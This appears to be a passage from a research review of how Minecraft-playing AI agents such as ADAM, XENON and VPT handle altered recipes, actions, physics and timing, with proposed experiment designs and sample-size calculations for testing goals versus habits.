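ADAM's success is not evidence that it has a goal either. Its designers specify the items it has to obtain, and YuShu's code gives the planner a list of those still missing. Before planning starts, the goal has little influence on what ADAM does. It studies the most recently unlocked action that it has not yet learned, and stops when its graph contains the items it needs. If it were asked for a stone axe instead of a diamond, it would follow the same rule and stop sooner. An agent with no particular goal could carry out the same experiments in the same order.

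ADAM also never had to discard a recipe it had learned by experiment, because it started the changed game with an empty graph. A harder test would let it complete its graph in ordinary Minecraft and then alter the recipes, as the Polycraft evaluators did. In the released code, ADAM studies only actions that are missing from its graph, so it would not retest an old recipe. GPT-4's prompt would include the results of the last three steps, from which it might detect that an action had stopped working, but the prompt would also still contain the old graph. Unless someone deleted the outdated entry, ADAM could keep repeating a recipe that no longer worked, as Voyager may have done. ADAM was later a baseline in tests of XENON.

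## XENON: changing both ingredients and required actions

Like ADAM, XENON keeps its recipes outside the language model, but it can also discard recipes that don't work. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tests XENON under changes to an item's ingredients and to the action that produces it.

### Seven altered items in a text game

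The experiment took place in MC-TextWorld, a text version of Minecraft's rules with no terrain, images or key presses. The agent reads its inventory and issues commands that combine an action ("mine", "craft" or "smelt") with an item, such as "mine diamond". A command always works if the agent has what the item requires and chooses the valid action, so a failure must come from a wrong recipe or a wrong action.

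To change a recipe, Lee and colleagues replaced one required item with another chosen at random from a pool of candidates. To change an action, they took an item that players normally craft and made it obtainable only by mining or only by smelting. An agent with all the materials for a bucket might then be unable to make one until it tries smelting.

They applied these changes at three levels of intensity, separately and together. The agents' prior knowledge consists of the language model's guesses and three human-written plans. This is enough to obtain 16 of the 67 goal items in the ordinary game, and 14, 11 and 9 at the three levels. The highest level alters only seven items, but many others can depend on them. For example, an agent that cannot work out a new recipe for the stone pickaxe never reaches iron.

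The score is Experienced Graph Accuracy (EGA), the share of goal items for which the agent's stored recipe exactly matches the true one:

$$\text{EGA}=\frac{1}{67}\sum_{v}\mathbb{1}\big[R(v,\hat G)=R(v,G^*)\big]$$

*G*\* is the true technology tree, *Ĝ* is the agent's version of it, and *R* is the set of items and quantities needed for goal item *v*. The bracket equals 1 if *R* is the same in both trees and 0 otherwise, so a pickaxe recipe with one stick instead of two scores 0. The formula does not include actions, but a changed action lowers the score indirectly, because an agent that never obtains an item cannot confirm its recipe.

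### Finding a recipe by analogy

XENON's planner, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first predicts every recipe. Only 8% of these predictions had the right items in the right quantities, and some included items that do not exist in Minecraft. XENON therefore has many recipes to correct even in the unmodified game.

The hard part for XENON is crafting or smelting an item for the first time. One success is enough to correct its guess at the recipe, because it then checks what disappeared from its inventory and stores that as the recipe. Bringing too many materials does no harm, since the game takes only what it needs.

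When a recipe seems wrong, XENON deletes it and adds one to the item's revision count. It then uses a network that converts text into numerical vectors to find the three items with the most similar names among those it has already obtained. The new trial recipe combines everything those three items required, with one of each tool and a quantity of each material equal to twice the revision count.

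Once the count passes three, XENON treats the item as possibly nonexistent. It removes the item from every recipe that requires it, so that a missing ingredient no longer means those recipes' products can't be obtained. In case the item does exist, XENON sets the item's trial recipe to eight of every material it has ever used in crafting.

This search would struggle with the wooden pickaxe made with dirt. None of the 67 goal items normally uses dirt, so dirt wouldn't appear in the recipes of similar tools or in the list of known materials. In the full game, XENON would probably pick up some dirt while digging and find the recipe by accident.

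Something similar happened with redstone, a mineral used in the game's machinery, when Lee and colleagues ran XENON in the full game with ordinary rules. XENON learned none of the six redstone recipes with Steve-1 as its controller, because it had never encountered redstone used as an ingredient and so could not propose it. It learned five of the six with a scripted controller, which gathered materials more reliably and so made XENON more likely to have redstone in its inventory.

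### Is the recipe wrong, or the action?

A failed command gives XENON no reason for the failure. For each item *v* and action *a*, it counts successes *S* and failures *F*, and rules the action out when

$$F(a,v)\ \ge\ S(a,v)+2$$

If an action fails twice for an item XENON has never obtained, XENON removes that action from the list and asks the language model to choose from the rest, showing the model which actions worked for similar items. If an action has worked for the item before and is still on the list, XENON reuses it without consulting the model.

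XENON assumes the recipe is wrong only after it has ruled out all three actions. It then revises the recipe by analogy and resets the item's counts to zero. The reset is necessary because even the right action fails with the wrong ingredients.

Suppose an item XENON has never made now needs both a new ingredient and smelting. XENON first fails six times with the old recipe, twice per action. If its first revised recipe happens to include everything the item needs, it fails at most four more times, with "craft" and "mine", so "smelt" works by the eleventh attempt. Because XENON must exhaust every action before revising a recipe, it needs many more attempts when there are many actions. It took about 1,400 steps to learn the ordinary game with three actions, and roughly 10,000 with 45.

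The same formula makes XENON slow to abandon an action that has often worked. If it has crafted an item 20 times, "craft" must fail 22 times before XENON rules it out. With two more failures each for "mine" and "smelt", XENON would fail 26 times before revising the recipe.

Some tolerance makes sense when a clumsy controller can spoil a correct plan. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, calculate how much is reasonable in a simple puzzle. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer always does. After *k* failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

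$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^{k}}$$

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Using the hammer is the better choice above about 44%, so an ideal player switches after the second failure. In MC-TextWorld, a correct command never fails, so one failure proves that the recipe or the action is wrong.

### Results with 67 goals

Lee and colleagues adapted four other agents for comparison. SC prompts the language model to correct its own recipes and actions after failures. DECKARD keeps the model's original recipe predictions but records which actions worked, and RAND keeps the predictions without recording actions. The fourth, a version of ADAM, collects eight of every known material before it tries anything new. This version starts with an empty inventory, whereas ADAM was given materials in its own recipe experiment, so the results are weak evidence about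 the original agent.

Each agent had 3,000 steps per run, and the researchers averaged results over 15 runs. XENON's EGA stayed near 0.97, or about 65 of the 67 items, at every level of every kind of change. The EGA of all four baselines fell as the changes became more extensive.

To see which part of XENON was responsible for its results, the researchers replaced its methods for correcting recipes and actions with either self-correction by the language model or no correction. The table gives the EGA in the ordinary game and at the highest level of change.

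| Recipes corrected by | Actions corrected by | Ordinary game | Ingredients changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | language model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON | nothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| language model | XENON | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| nothing | XENON | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| nothing | nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

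In the ordinary game, the language model corrected its choice of actions almost as well as XENON's counts did. When the valid actions changed, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.12, the same as the agent's score with no action correction. With the language model's corrections, the agent knew about 62 recipes in the ordinary game and about eight in the altered one.

The model did better with recipes. When ingredients were changed, self-correction more than doubled its score, from 0.13 to 0.30, although Lee and colleagues call self-correction ineffective when the rules conflict with the model's prior knowledge. That is about 20 recipes instead of nine, far short of XENON's 65.

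The size of these drops also depends on where the altered items are in the technology tree. With no correction of either kind, the agent lost about 22 recipes when the ingredients of seven items changed. Most of the lost recipes had not changed, and the agent probably lost them because it could no longer make the tools or materials needed to reach them. A low EGA therefore does not mean that the agent had that many outdated beliefs.

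### Why the model repeated its mistakes

The published examples of self-correction come from ordinary Minecraft, where players craft iron nuggets from an iron ingot. The model had tried to mine a nugget and failed. When prompted to explain the failure, it cited a lack of iron ore, although its inventory contained two pieces of ore and two ingots. It then selected mining again. Because this error concerned the ordinary rules, the examples show poor diagnosis of a failure, not correct knowledge of an old rule overriding a new one.

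The prompts made changed actions even harder to handle. Their example of how to analyse a failure shows an agent failing to smelt a wooden pickaxe and explains that it should craft the pickaxe instead. This advice is misleading in a game where some crafted items now require smelting, much as outdated error messages may have misled Voyager. The prompts also do not mention that the rules might differ from ordinary Minecraft, although GPT-4 received that warning in Mars. The score of 0.12 therefore comes from a small model with unhelpful instructions.

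Reflection can fail in other models too. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a guide to a dungeon game in which they had to craft a weapon and defeat a boss. GPT-4.1 mini won 70% of games with a correct guide, 16% with no guide and 12% with a guide that contained an invalid recipe. With the invalid recipe, it still won 12% when it could review its failures and try up to three times. The games were still winnable, since human players with the invalid recipe won 44% of theirs.

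It is unclear whether a larger planner would solve the problem. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite rules such as "wall is stop". They compared the probability a model gave to a move that fitted the current rule with the probability it gave to a move that fitted the rule's usual meaning. When the rules were in plain language, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 favoured the familiar move by 0.18, a stronger bias than in the 8-billion version. When the same rules were in computer code, the 70-billion version favoured the correct move by 0.29.

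That test measured only single predictions, but stronger models seem to have an advantage in learning from failed attempts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had models play 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules several times. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max revised their beliefs after unexpected results, while weaker models sometimes repeated actions that no longer worked. In the same surrounding program, average scores ranged from 22 for GPT-5 Mini to 61 for Claude Opus 5.5.

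Scores also depended on what the surrounding program let the model remember. Kimi K3 averaged 32 with no memory of earlier episodes, 40 with written lessons and 48 with the full record of play. Written lessons can preserve mistakes. After one combination of ingredients failed, an agent using Opus 5 added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. XENON avoids this particular problem by resetting its counts whenever it revises a recipe.

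No one appears to have repeated XENON's changed-rule test with a strong 2026 model correcting itself. *MineEvolve* (2026) introduces an agent that repairs its plans after failures. It reports results with planners up to GPT-5.5, but only under Minecraft's ordinary rules.

### When the rules change partway through

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues let each agent learn the ordinary game for 1,500 steps, then changed the rules for seven items and continued for another 1,500. XENON relearned all seven recipes in every condition. When only the ingredients changed, SC relearned 80% of them, which is more evidence that self-correction helps somewhat with recipes. When the actions changed, none of the baselines relearned any.

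The researchers told every agent which items had changed, but not how, so the agents did not have to notice the change, as agents in Polycraft did. A harder version would give no warning and vary how often XENON had made an item before the change. If XENON followed the counting rule above, it would take longer to recover with the items it had made most often.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related agent without warning it that a rule would change. The agent also stores rules outside an unchanging language model. It uses a rule only after separate observations have supported it, and narrows or retires the rule when it finds counterexamples. In a grid game, the key that opened a door was switched after 20 of 40 episodes. In the two versions of the game with the most unusual rules, the agent's success rate rose after the switch, from 62% to 95% in one and from 78% to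 82% in the other. The same agent without learned rules almost never succeeded, before or after the switch.

Language models that must detect such changes themselves often miss them. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), eight models experimented to discover hidden decision rules, which then changed without notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 out of 100 for identifying what had changed, GPT-6 Sol scored 48 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6. The models could keep the results of their experiments, but no outside program discarded old rules for them.

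### Persistence that designers supplied

Much of XENON's flexibility comes from the program around its language model, because the program stops the agent from repeating failed actions. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave agents the correct recipes for redstone items, so the agents only had to find the valid actions. The language model never completed a task, either on its own or with self-correction. An agent that chose actions at random but used XENON's memory of successes and failures did well when there were few actions. With up to 45 actions, random choice became slow and unreliable, while XENON, whose model helps narrow the search, still succeeded every time in about 50 steps.

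The program also keeps XENON working towards items it has not obtained. XENON's next target is always one of the least-revised items within reach, so a failed item comes up again later. XENON's score stayed near perfect even with a 4-billion-parameter planner and one human-written plan instead of three.

Whether this robustness is evidence about goals depends on whether the claim is about the complete agent or the language model inside it. When an action stops producing an item, the complete agent tries another, and if that fails too, it changes the ingredients. For someone deciding whether to use XENON, which component is responsible doesn't matter. But its designers programmed that behaviour, so it is not evidence that training gave the language model a goal or taught it to give up failed methods. The 0.97 alone does not show how often the model repeats its mistakes when left to correct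 itself. The EGA also measures knowledge. XENON could know all 67 recipes without preferring any of the items, and the experiment did not test its preferences by making an item worthless.

Training can produce this kind of switching without a hand-written rule. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on records of the key-and-hammer puzzle and similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. For rules that changed in 5% of games, the models' probability of switching after two failures rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when the key is still more likely to work, it fell from 22% to 10%.

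The result depended on how often the models already switched. When the original records contained a switch in at most one in 232 decisions made after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and it can strengthen switching only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the researchers expected about 35 such groups. At the one-in-232 rate, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four to eight times as much training.

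A policy trained only on ordinary Minecraft recipes has no examples in training of a new ingredient working where the old one failed. If the same mechanism operates in Minecraft, further reinforcement learning with those recipes would strengthen the old crafting routine, while training in worlds with varied recipes could teach the policy to switch. The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and chose between only two tools, so the 35-group figure is unlikely to apply to Minecraft.

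## Physics, timing and the tests that are missing

Most rule changes researchers have tried on Minecraft agents involve recipes and tools. Much less work covers physics (how blocks, creatures and players move) or timing (how long actions take, and whether the game waits for the agent to decide). The limited evidence on both comes mainly from other games, or from changes engineers made to help an agent learn.

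### Wind, falling logs and upside-down gravity

No one appears to have published a test of how a trained policy or a language-model agent handles altered physics in full Minecraft. The Polycraft trials came closest, with a wind that pushed the player. The organisers of the 2020 and 2021 MineRL finals changed unspecified dynamics, but they retrained every entry. Tang and colleagues changed what terrain does to the player in Mars, but Mars is built on Crafter, whose flat grid has no gravity to alter.

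Physics tests in other games show problems that a Minecraft experimenter would have to watch for. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of slingshot puzzles, includes a version in which gravity pulls objects towards the sky, with platforms added to stop them from flying away. Reversed gravity lets objects roll up ramps, so the same change can make one puzzle harder and another easier. *PACE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that write code, often changes many things at once. One stage combines heavy gravity with slippery particles, a sideways force, a limit on mass and a shorter time limit. An agent that fails may have misjudged any of these or run out of time.

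Unlike a recipe change, a physics change in Minecraft often has an effect that is immediately visible on screen. If logs fell like sand, for example, the next log would drop into view straight ahead, whereas VPT normally looks up to reach the rest of the trunk. A policy that attacks any trunk it sees would keep chopping, and so would an agent with the goal of collecting wood. Only a policy that looks up after a fixed number of hits would fail. The test could therefore detect a fixed sequence of actions, but it could not distinguish a habit of attacking visible trunks from a goal of collecting wood.

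Weaker gravity would be more informative. An ordinary jump clears one block. At half the gravity, a player would rise roughly twice as high and could clear a two-block wall, while the usual path around the wall would still work. An agent that kept walking around the wall might be following a habit, or might not have discovered that it can jump higher. The experimenter could let it jump in the open first so that it has a chance to find out. For VPT, that jump would have to fall within its 6.4-second memory.

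### Faster mining as a training aid

DreamerV3 played Minecraft with altered timing. Hafner and colleagues used an easier block-breaking setting from earlier work because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold down the attack button for the 60 ticks it normally takes to break a log.

If a policy attacks with probability *q* at each tick, its chance of holding the button for 60 ticks is

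$$P(\text{60 ticks without a break})=q^{60}$$

This is 5% for *q* = 0.95, 55% for 0.99 and 99.4% for 0.9999. VPT's attack probability in front of a tree is often above 0.9999, so it can finish mining without interruption. DreamerV3 can't reach that probability, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% random choice into its actions. At the ordinary mining speed, that 1% alone would interrupt almost half of its attempts, however high a probability the network assigned to attacking.

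Faster mining changes the game's rules, but it did not test DreamerV3's robustness because the setting was the same in training and evaluation. The same is true of keeping the jump key down for four ticks and of removing a rule that ended episodes when diamond ore broke, often before the agent had picked up the diamond. These changes do affect comparisons between agents. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, compared with 20% for VPT, but VPT had to hold the mining button for the full time.

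In a frozen test, an experimenter could double block-breaking time and record when a trained policy releases the attack button. If it stops after the usual number of ticks, it has learned a timed movement. If it holds on until the block breaks, it is responding to what it sees, though a habit of attacking unbroken blocks would produce the same behavior.

### An agent inside an AI-generated game

Elefant's blog post *AI agent breaks AI generated Minecraft* describes a much stranger change of game. Elefant, which makes a Minecraft-playing agent, put the agent into Oasis, an AI model that learned from videos to generate a Minecraft-like game without any game code. The agent could move around and interact with things, but after a few seconds both models tended to collapse into noise. Elefant thinks each was probably receiving data unlike its training data. That is plausible, since an odd picture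 can lead the agent to take an odd action, which leads Oasis to generate an even odder picture.

The post is an anecdote. It doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate, or compare the agent with a person playing Oasis for the same length of time. Oasis also has no written rules, so nobody could say which rule had changed or whether the agent's usual actions should still have worked.

### When the game does not wait

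Language-model agents raise another timing problem, because they can take many seconds to choose an action. Some experimenters pause the game while the agent decides. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft test system whose world advances only while the agent is using a tool or its character is dead. In real-time play, as in KradleBench (November 2026), the world keeps running. A reply that takes five seconds then arrives 100 ticks after the scene it responds to, and a zombie that was ten blocks away may already be hitting the player.

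*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by running the same 50 tasks, drawn from games other than Minecraft and imitation websites, under different clocks. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused for it and 14% when it didn't. It completed 30% under a third clock, which advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, whatever its actual speed, so slow servers explain only part of the drop. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but under time pressure it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

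Delay can even reverse the ranking of two agents. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol and Jev on simple games such as Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per reply, while Jev, a model that picks from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each reply. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. The physics and objectives were the same throughout, so the fall in GPT-6.1-sol's score is a capability failure and isn't evidence about its goals.

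A changed recipe could produce the same kind of failure. An unfamiliar result may make a model reason for longer, and the delay can itself hurt performance if the game keeps running. An experimenter can separate the effect of the delay from the difficulty of the new recipe by testing the old and new recipes with the game both paused and running. If the new recipe lowered success by 10 percentage points when the game was paused and by 40 when it was running, the agent could evidently work out most of what it needed, but too slowly.

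VPT acts once per tick in a simulator that waits for each action, so slow hardware doesn't hurt its performance. Delivering each action a few ticks late would test how well it handles delay. Turning the camera towards a tree would probably suffer more than holding down the attack button, because the agent would keep correcting its aim based on outdated frames.

### Tests so far

The table sorts published tests by what changed and by the kind of agent. "None known" means we know of no such test, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist.

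| What changed | Trained policy, frozen | Trained policy, retrained | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and tools | DreamerV3 in Mars and a policy in NovelGym, both grid games; none known in full Minecraft | the same two | ADAM and Voyager in the full game, XENON in a text game, several agents in Mars |
| Textures | recoloured objects in Crafter; none known in Minecraft | MineRL finals, 2019 and 2020 | none known |
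| Biomes and starting scenes | Plains to Flat, MineDojo's new scenes, GROOT in MCU, VPT's rearranged scenes | MineRL research final, 2021 | changed terrain in Mars |
| Physics | none known | MineRL finals, 2020 and 2021, details unpublished | none known in Minecraft |
| Timing | none known | DreamerV3 with faster mining, as a training aid only | none known in Minecraft with paused and running clocks compared |
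| Value of the outcome | none known | none known | none known |

Two gaps matter most for questions about goals. First, no known experiment gives a frozen policy a changed recipe in full Minecraft, where it would have to move items around a real crafting grid. Second, the bottom row is empty. It covers devaluation, one of psychologists' two standard tests for habit. It would be one of the easier rows to start filling, because an experimenter can put a finished pickaxe in the inventory without altering the game's code.

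The texture gap for language-model agents is less serious. Many of them receive text descriptions, so new textures would not affect them at all.

### Twenty-seven hours to the Ender Dragon

Agents in late 2026 can handle much longer tests than those in the table. In October, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a team of four agents, each running Gemini 4 Argon, had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents started with nothing in a random world, on Easy difficulty with the ordinary rules. Their instructions gave the objective but no strategy. Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs that controlled its character through MineFlayer, the software layer that Voyager also uses, and read the text that came back.

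The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Each character died about once every 11 minutes, mostly to monsters. Delay may have contributed to the deaths. The run covered about 81 days of game time, as expected if the game never paused for the agents, and each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. There is no run with pauses for comparison.

The agents repeatedly changed their methods when something failed. Early on, one of them found that MineFlayer's crafting did not behave as expected and warned the others. A helper function with the fix ended up in 655 of the programs. Later, the dragon killed them 69 times. About 21 hours in, an agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. It worked out that they could climb the pillars by stacking dirt and break the crystals by hand. The team destroyed all ten over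 the next few hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one.

This is good evidence that the complete system can keep working towards a stated outcome for more than a day. A fixed sequence of actions would not have recovered from so many failures. But nearly everything the agents needed to know, including how the crystals work, was probably in Gemini's training text. Faldor and colleagues say that the run does not test play in an unfamiliar game. MineFlayer also gives the positions of blocks hidden behind solid rock, which removes much of the search. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with that kind of access, but in 32% to 40% when their tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched.

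Repeating the run with a changed recipe would show whether the agents persist when their knowledge is wrong, not just when their programs fail. Changing the recipe for the wooden pickaxe would test this within minutes. Changing the recipe for the Eye of Ender, the item that leads players to the dragon's portal, would be a harder test, because the agents would already have spent hours collecting the ordinary ingredients. In either case, the experimenter would need to check which recipes MineFlayer lists, because the old ones could mislead the agents much as MineFlayer's messages may have misled Voyager.

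Faldor and colleagues estimate that the four players' tokens up to the win cost $520 at an introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. Ten full runs with the ordinary recipe and ten with the new one would cost about $10,400 to $20,800, or more if the agents took longer in the changed game. Stopping each run after four hours would reduce the total to about $1,500 to $3,000, if spending is roughly even over time. The players had diamonds within two hours, so this limit would leave ample time to test an early recipe change. With ten runs per group, only a large effect would be detectable. If all ten ordinary runs found a diamond and five of the changed ones did, Fisher's exact test would give *p* = 0.03, but if six of the changed ones did, it would give 0.09.

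### Worlds that differ in one hidden fact

Yi and colleagues also give a good example of control conditions. They built pairs of worlds and ran the same script in both to check that their system kept hidden information from the agent.

In a hidden-difference pair, the worlds differ only in something the agent has no evidence about, such as which of two walled-off places contains an ore. The agent's tools should do the same thing in both worlds. If they go to the ore in each world, information has leaked. A control version shows the agent the ore first, to confirm that the tools can mine it once they have a record of it. In a false-belief pair, something the agent has seen changes out of view in one of the worlds, such as an open square on its route turning to stone. The tools should still plan a path through that square in both worlds, even though the path is blocked in one of them.

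The same designs work for recipes. If two worlds differ only in the recipe for a wooden pickaxe, the agent cannot tell them apart until it opens the recipe book or tries to craft, so its behaviour before then should not differ beyond chance. If it does, the experimenter has accidentally changed something else. In the version with the evidence shown first, the experimenter would display the new recipe and check that the agent can follow it. For a false-belief test, the agent would make a pickaxe in the ordinary way, lose it, and need another after the recipe had changed. Its next attempt should use the old ingredients, so only later attempts count as evidence of inflexibility.

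In their main experiments, Yi and colleagues use ten starting worlds and run each model five times in each world under each condition. For each world, they average the five runs under each condition and subtract one average from the other. They then average the ten differences. An unusually difficult world therefore counts against both conditions equally.

### A frozen recipe test for VPT

VPT is a sensible choice for the missing recipe test because its weights are public and its ordinary behaviour is well documented. Without training it further, the experimenter could test it on the pickaxe made with dirt, running four versions of the game from the same starting worlds. The agent would start every version with some dirt in its inventory, so that the new ingredient is always available and the screens match.

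| Version | What makes a wooden pickaxe | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | planks and sticks | baseline |
| Changed | planks and dirt | the test itself |
| Delayed | planks and sticks, but the pickaxe appears after three seconds | control for the unfamiliar image |
| Either | both recipes | a change that leaves the old route working |

VPT has rarely if ever seen a correctly filled grid with an empty output square, so in the changed version that unfamiliar image could disrupt the policy whatever its goals. The delayed version tests for this. If VPT sees the image for three seconds and then takes the pickaxe, the image alone is a poor explanation for failure in the changed version. If the delay disrupts VPT, the changed version provides little evidence about habits or goals. This control does not cover dirt inside the grid, which VPT would see if it clicked the pickaxe in the recipe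 book, so the experimenter should analyse those attempts separately.

In the version with both recipes, VPT's old actions still produce a pickaxe, so its success rate should not change. A drop would suggest a fault in the modification. This version also shows how often VPT puts dirt in the grid by accident, which is needed to judge whether it does so deliberately when the old recipe stops working.

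If VPT drags its materials into place and never finds the new recipe, it will almost certainly fail to reach iron, which would reveal little on its own. The experimenter should therefore record every arrangement in the grid and compare the versions on these measures:

- how many times VPT repeats the old pattern before it tries another
- how often it includes dirt, compared with its accidental rate
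- whether it opens the recipe book more often after a failure
- whether it leaves to mine stone without a pickaxe
- what it collects if it succeeds and the experimenter then removes the pickaxe.

The record of each attempt should also include whether the previous failure was still within VPT's memory. If it was, repeating the attempt is stronger evidence of habit.

Further episodes could include the devaluation test suggested earlier, in which VPT starts with a finished stone pickaxe. If it lays out planks and sticks as often as when it starts without one, that would be good evidence of habit, provided it can use a pickaxe it did not make.

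### How many episodes it would take

VPT chooses its actions partly at random, so the experimenter needs enough episodes to tell a real effect from chance. To compare two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at a 5% significance level, with an 80% probability of detecting the difference if it exists, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The table starts from VPT's ordinary success rates for two items and uses Jucys and colleagues' figure of roughly 15 minutes of processor time per episode.

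| Measure | Fall to detect | Episodes per group | Processor time, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron pickaxe | 80% to 60% | about 79 | about 40 hours |
| diamond pickaxe | 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | about 1,150 hours |

VPT was trained to make a diamond pickaxe, but it does so too rarely for the pickaxe to be a good measure here. Testing DreamerV3 on diamonds would be even harder because it obtains them in only 0.4% of episodes. Detecting a fall to 0.2% would take nearly 12,000 episodes per group.

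A collapse in the changed version would be obvious from about ten episodes. The two control versions need larger groups because the experimenter wants to rule out even a moderate drop in them. Comparing three altered versions with the ordinary one also increases the risk of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by three to correct for this raises the requirement to about 105 episodes per group, or 420 episodes and 105 processor hours in total. Using the same worlds for all four versions might reduce this somewhat, though VPT's random choices would still make the episodes diverge.

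To avoid running many repeated episodes, Jucys and colleagues compared VPT's action probabilities, which stay the same whenever it receives the same sequence of frames. An experimenter could record one failed and one successful crafting attempt, feed both clips to the network, and read off how likely it is to repeat the old pattern, open the recipe book or walk away. This takes seconds and can detect a shift too small to alter most episodes. But it covers only the moments in the clips, so full episodes would still be needed to find out whether the shift ever leads VPT to the dirt.
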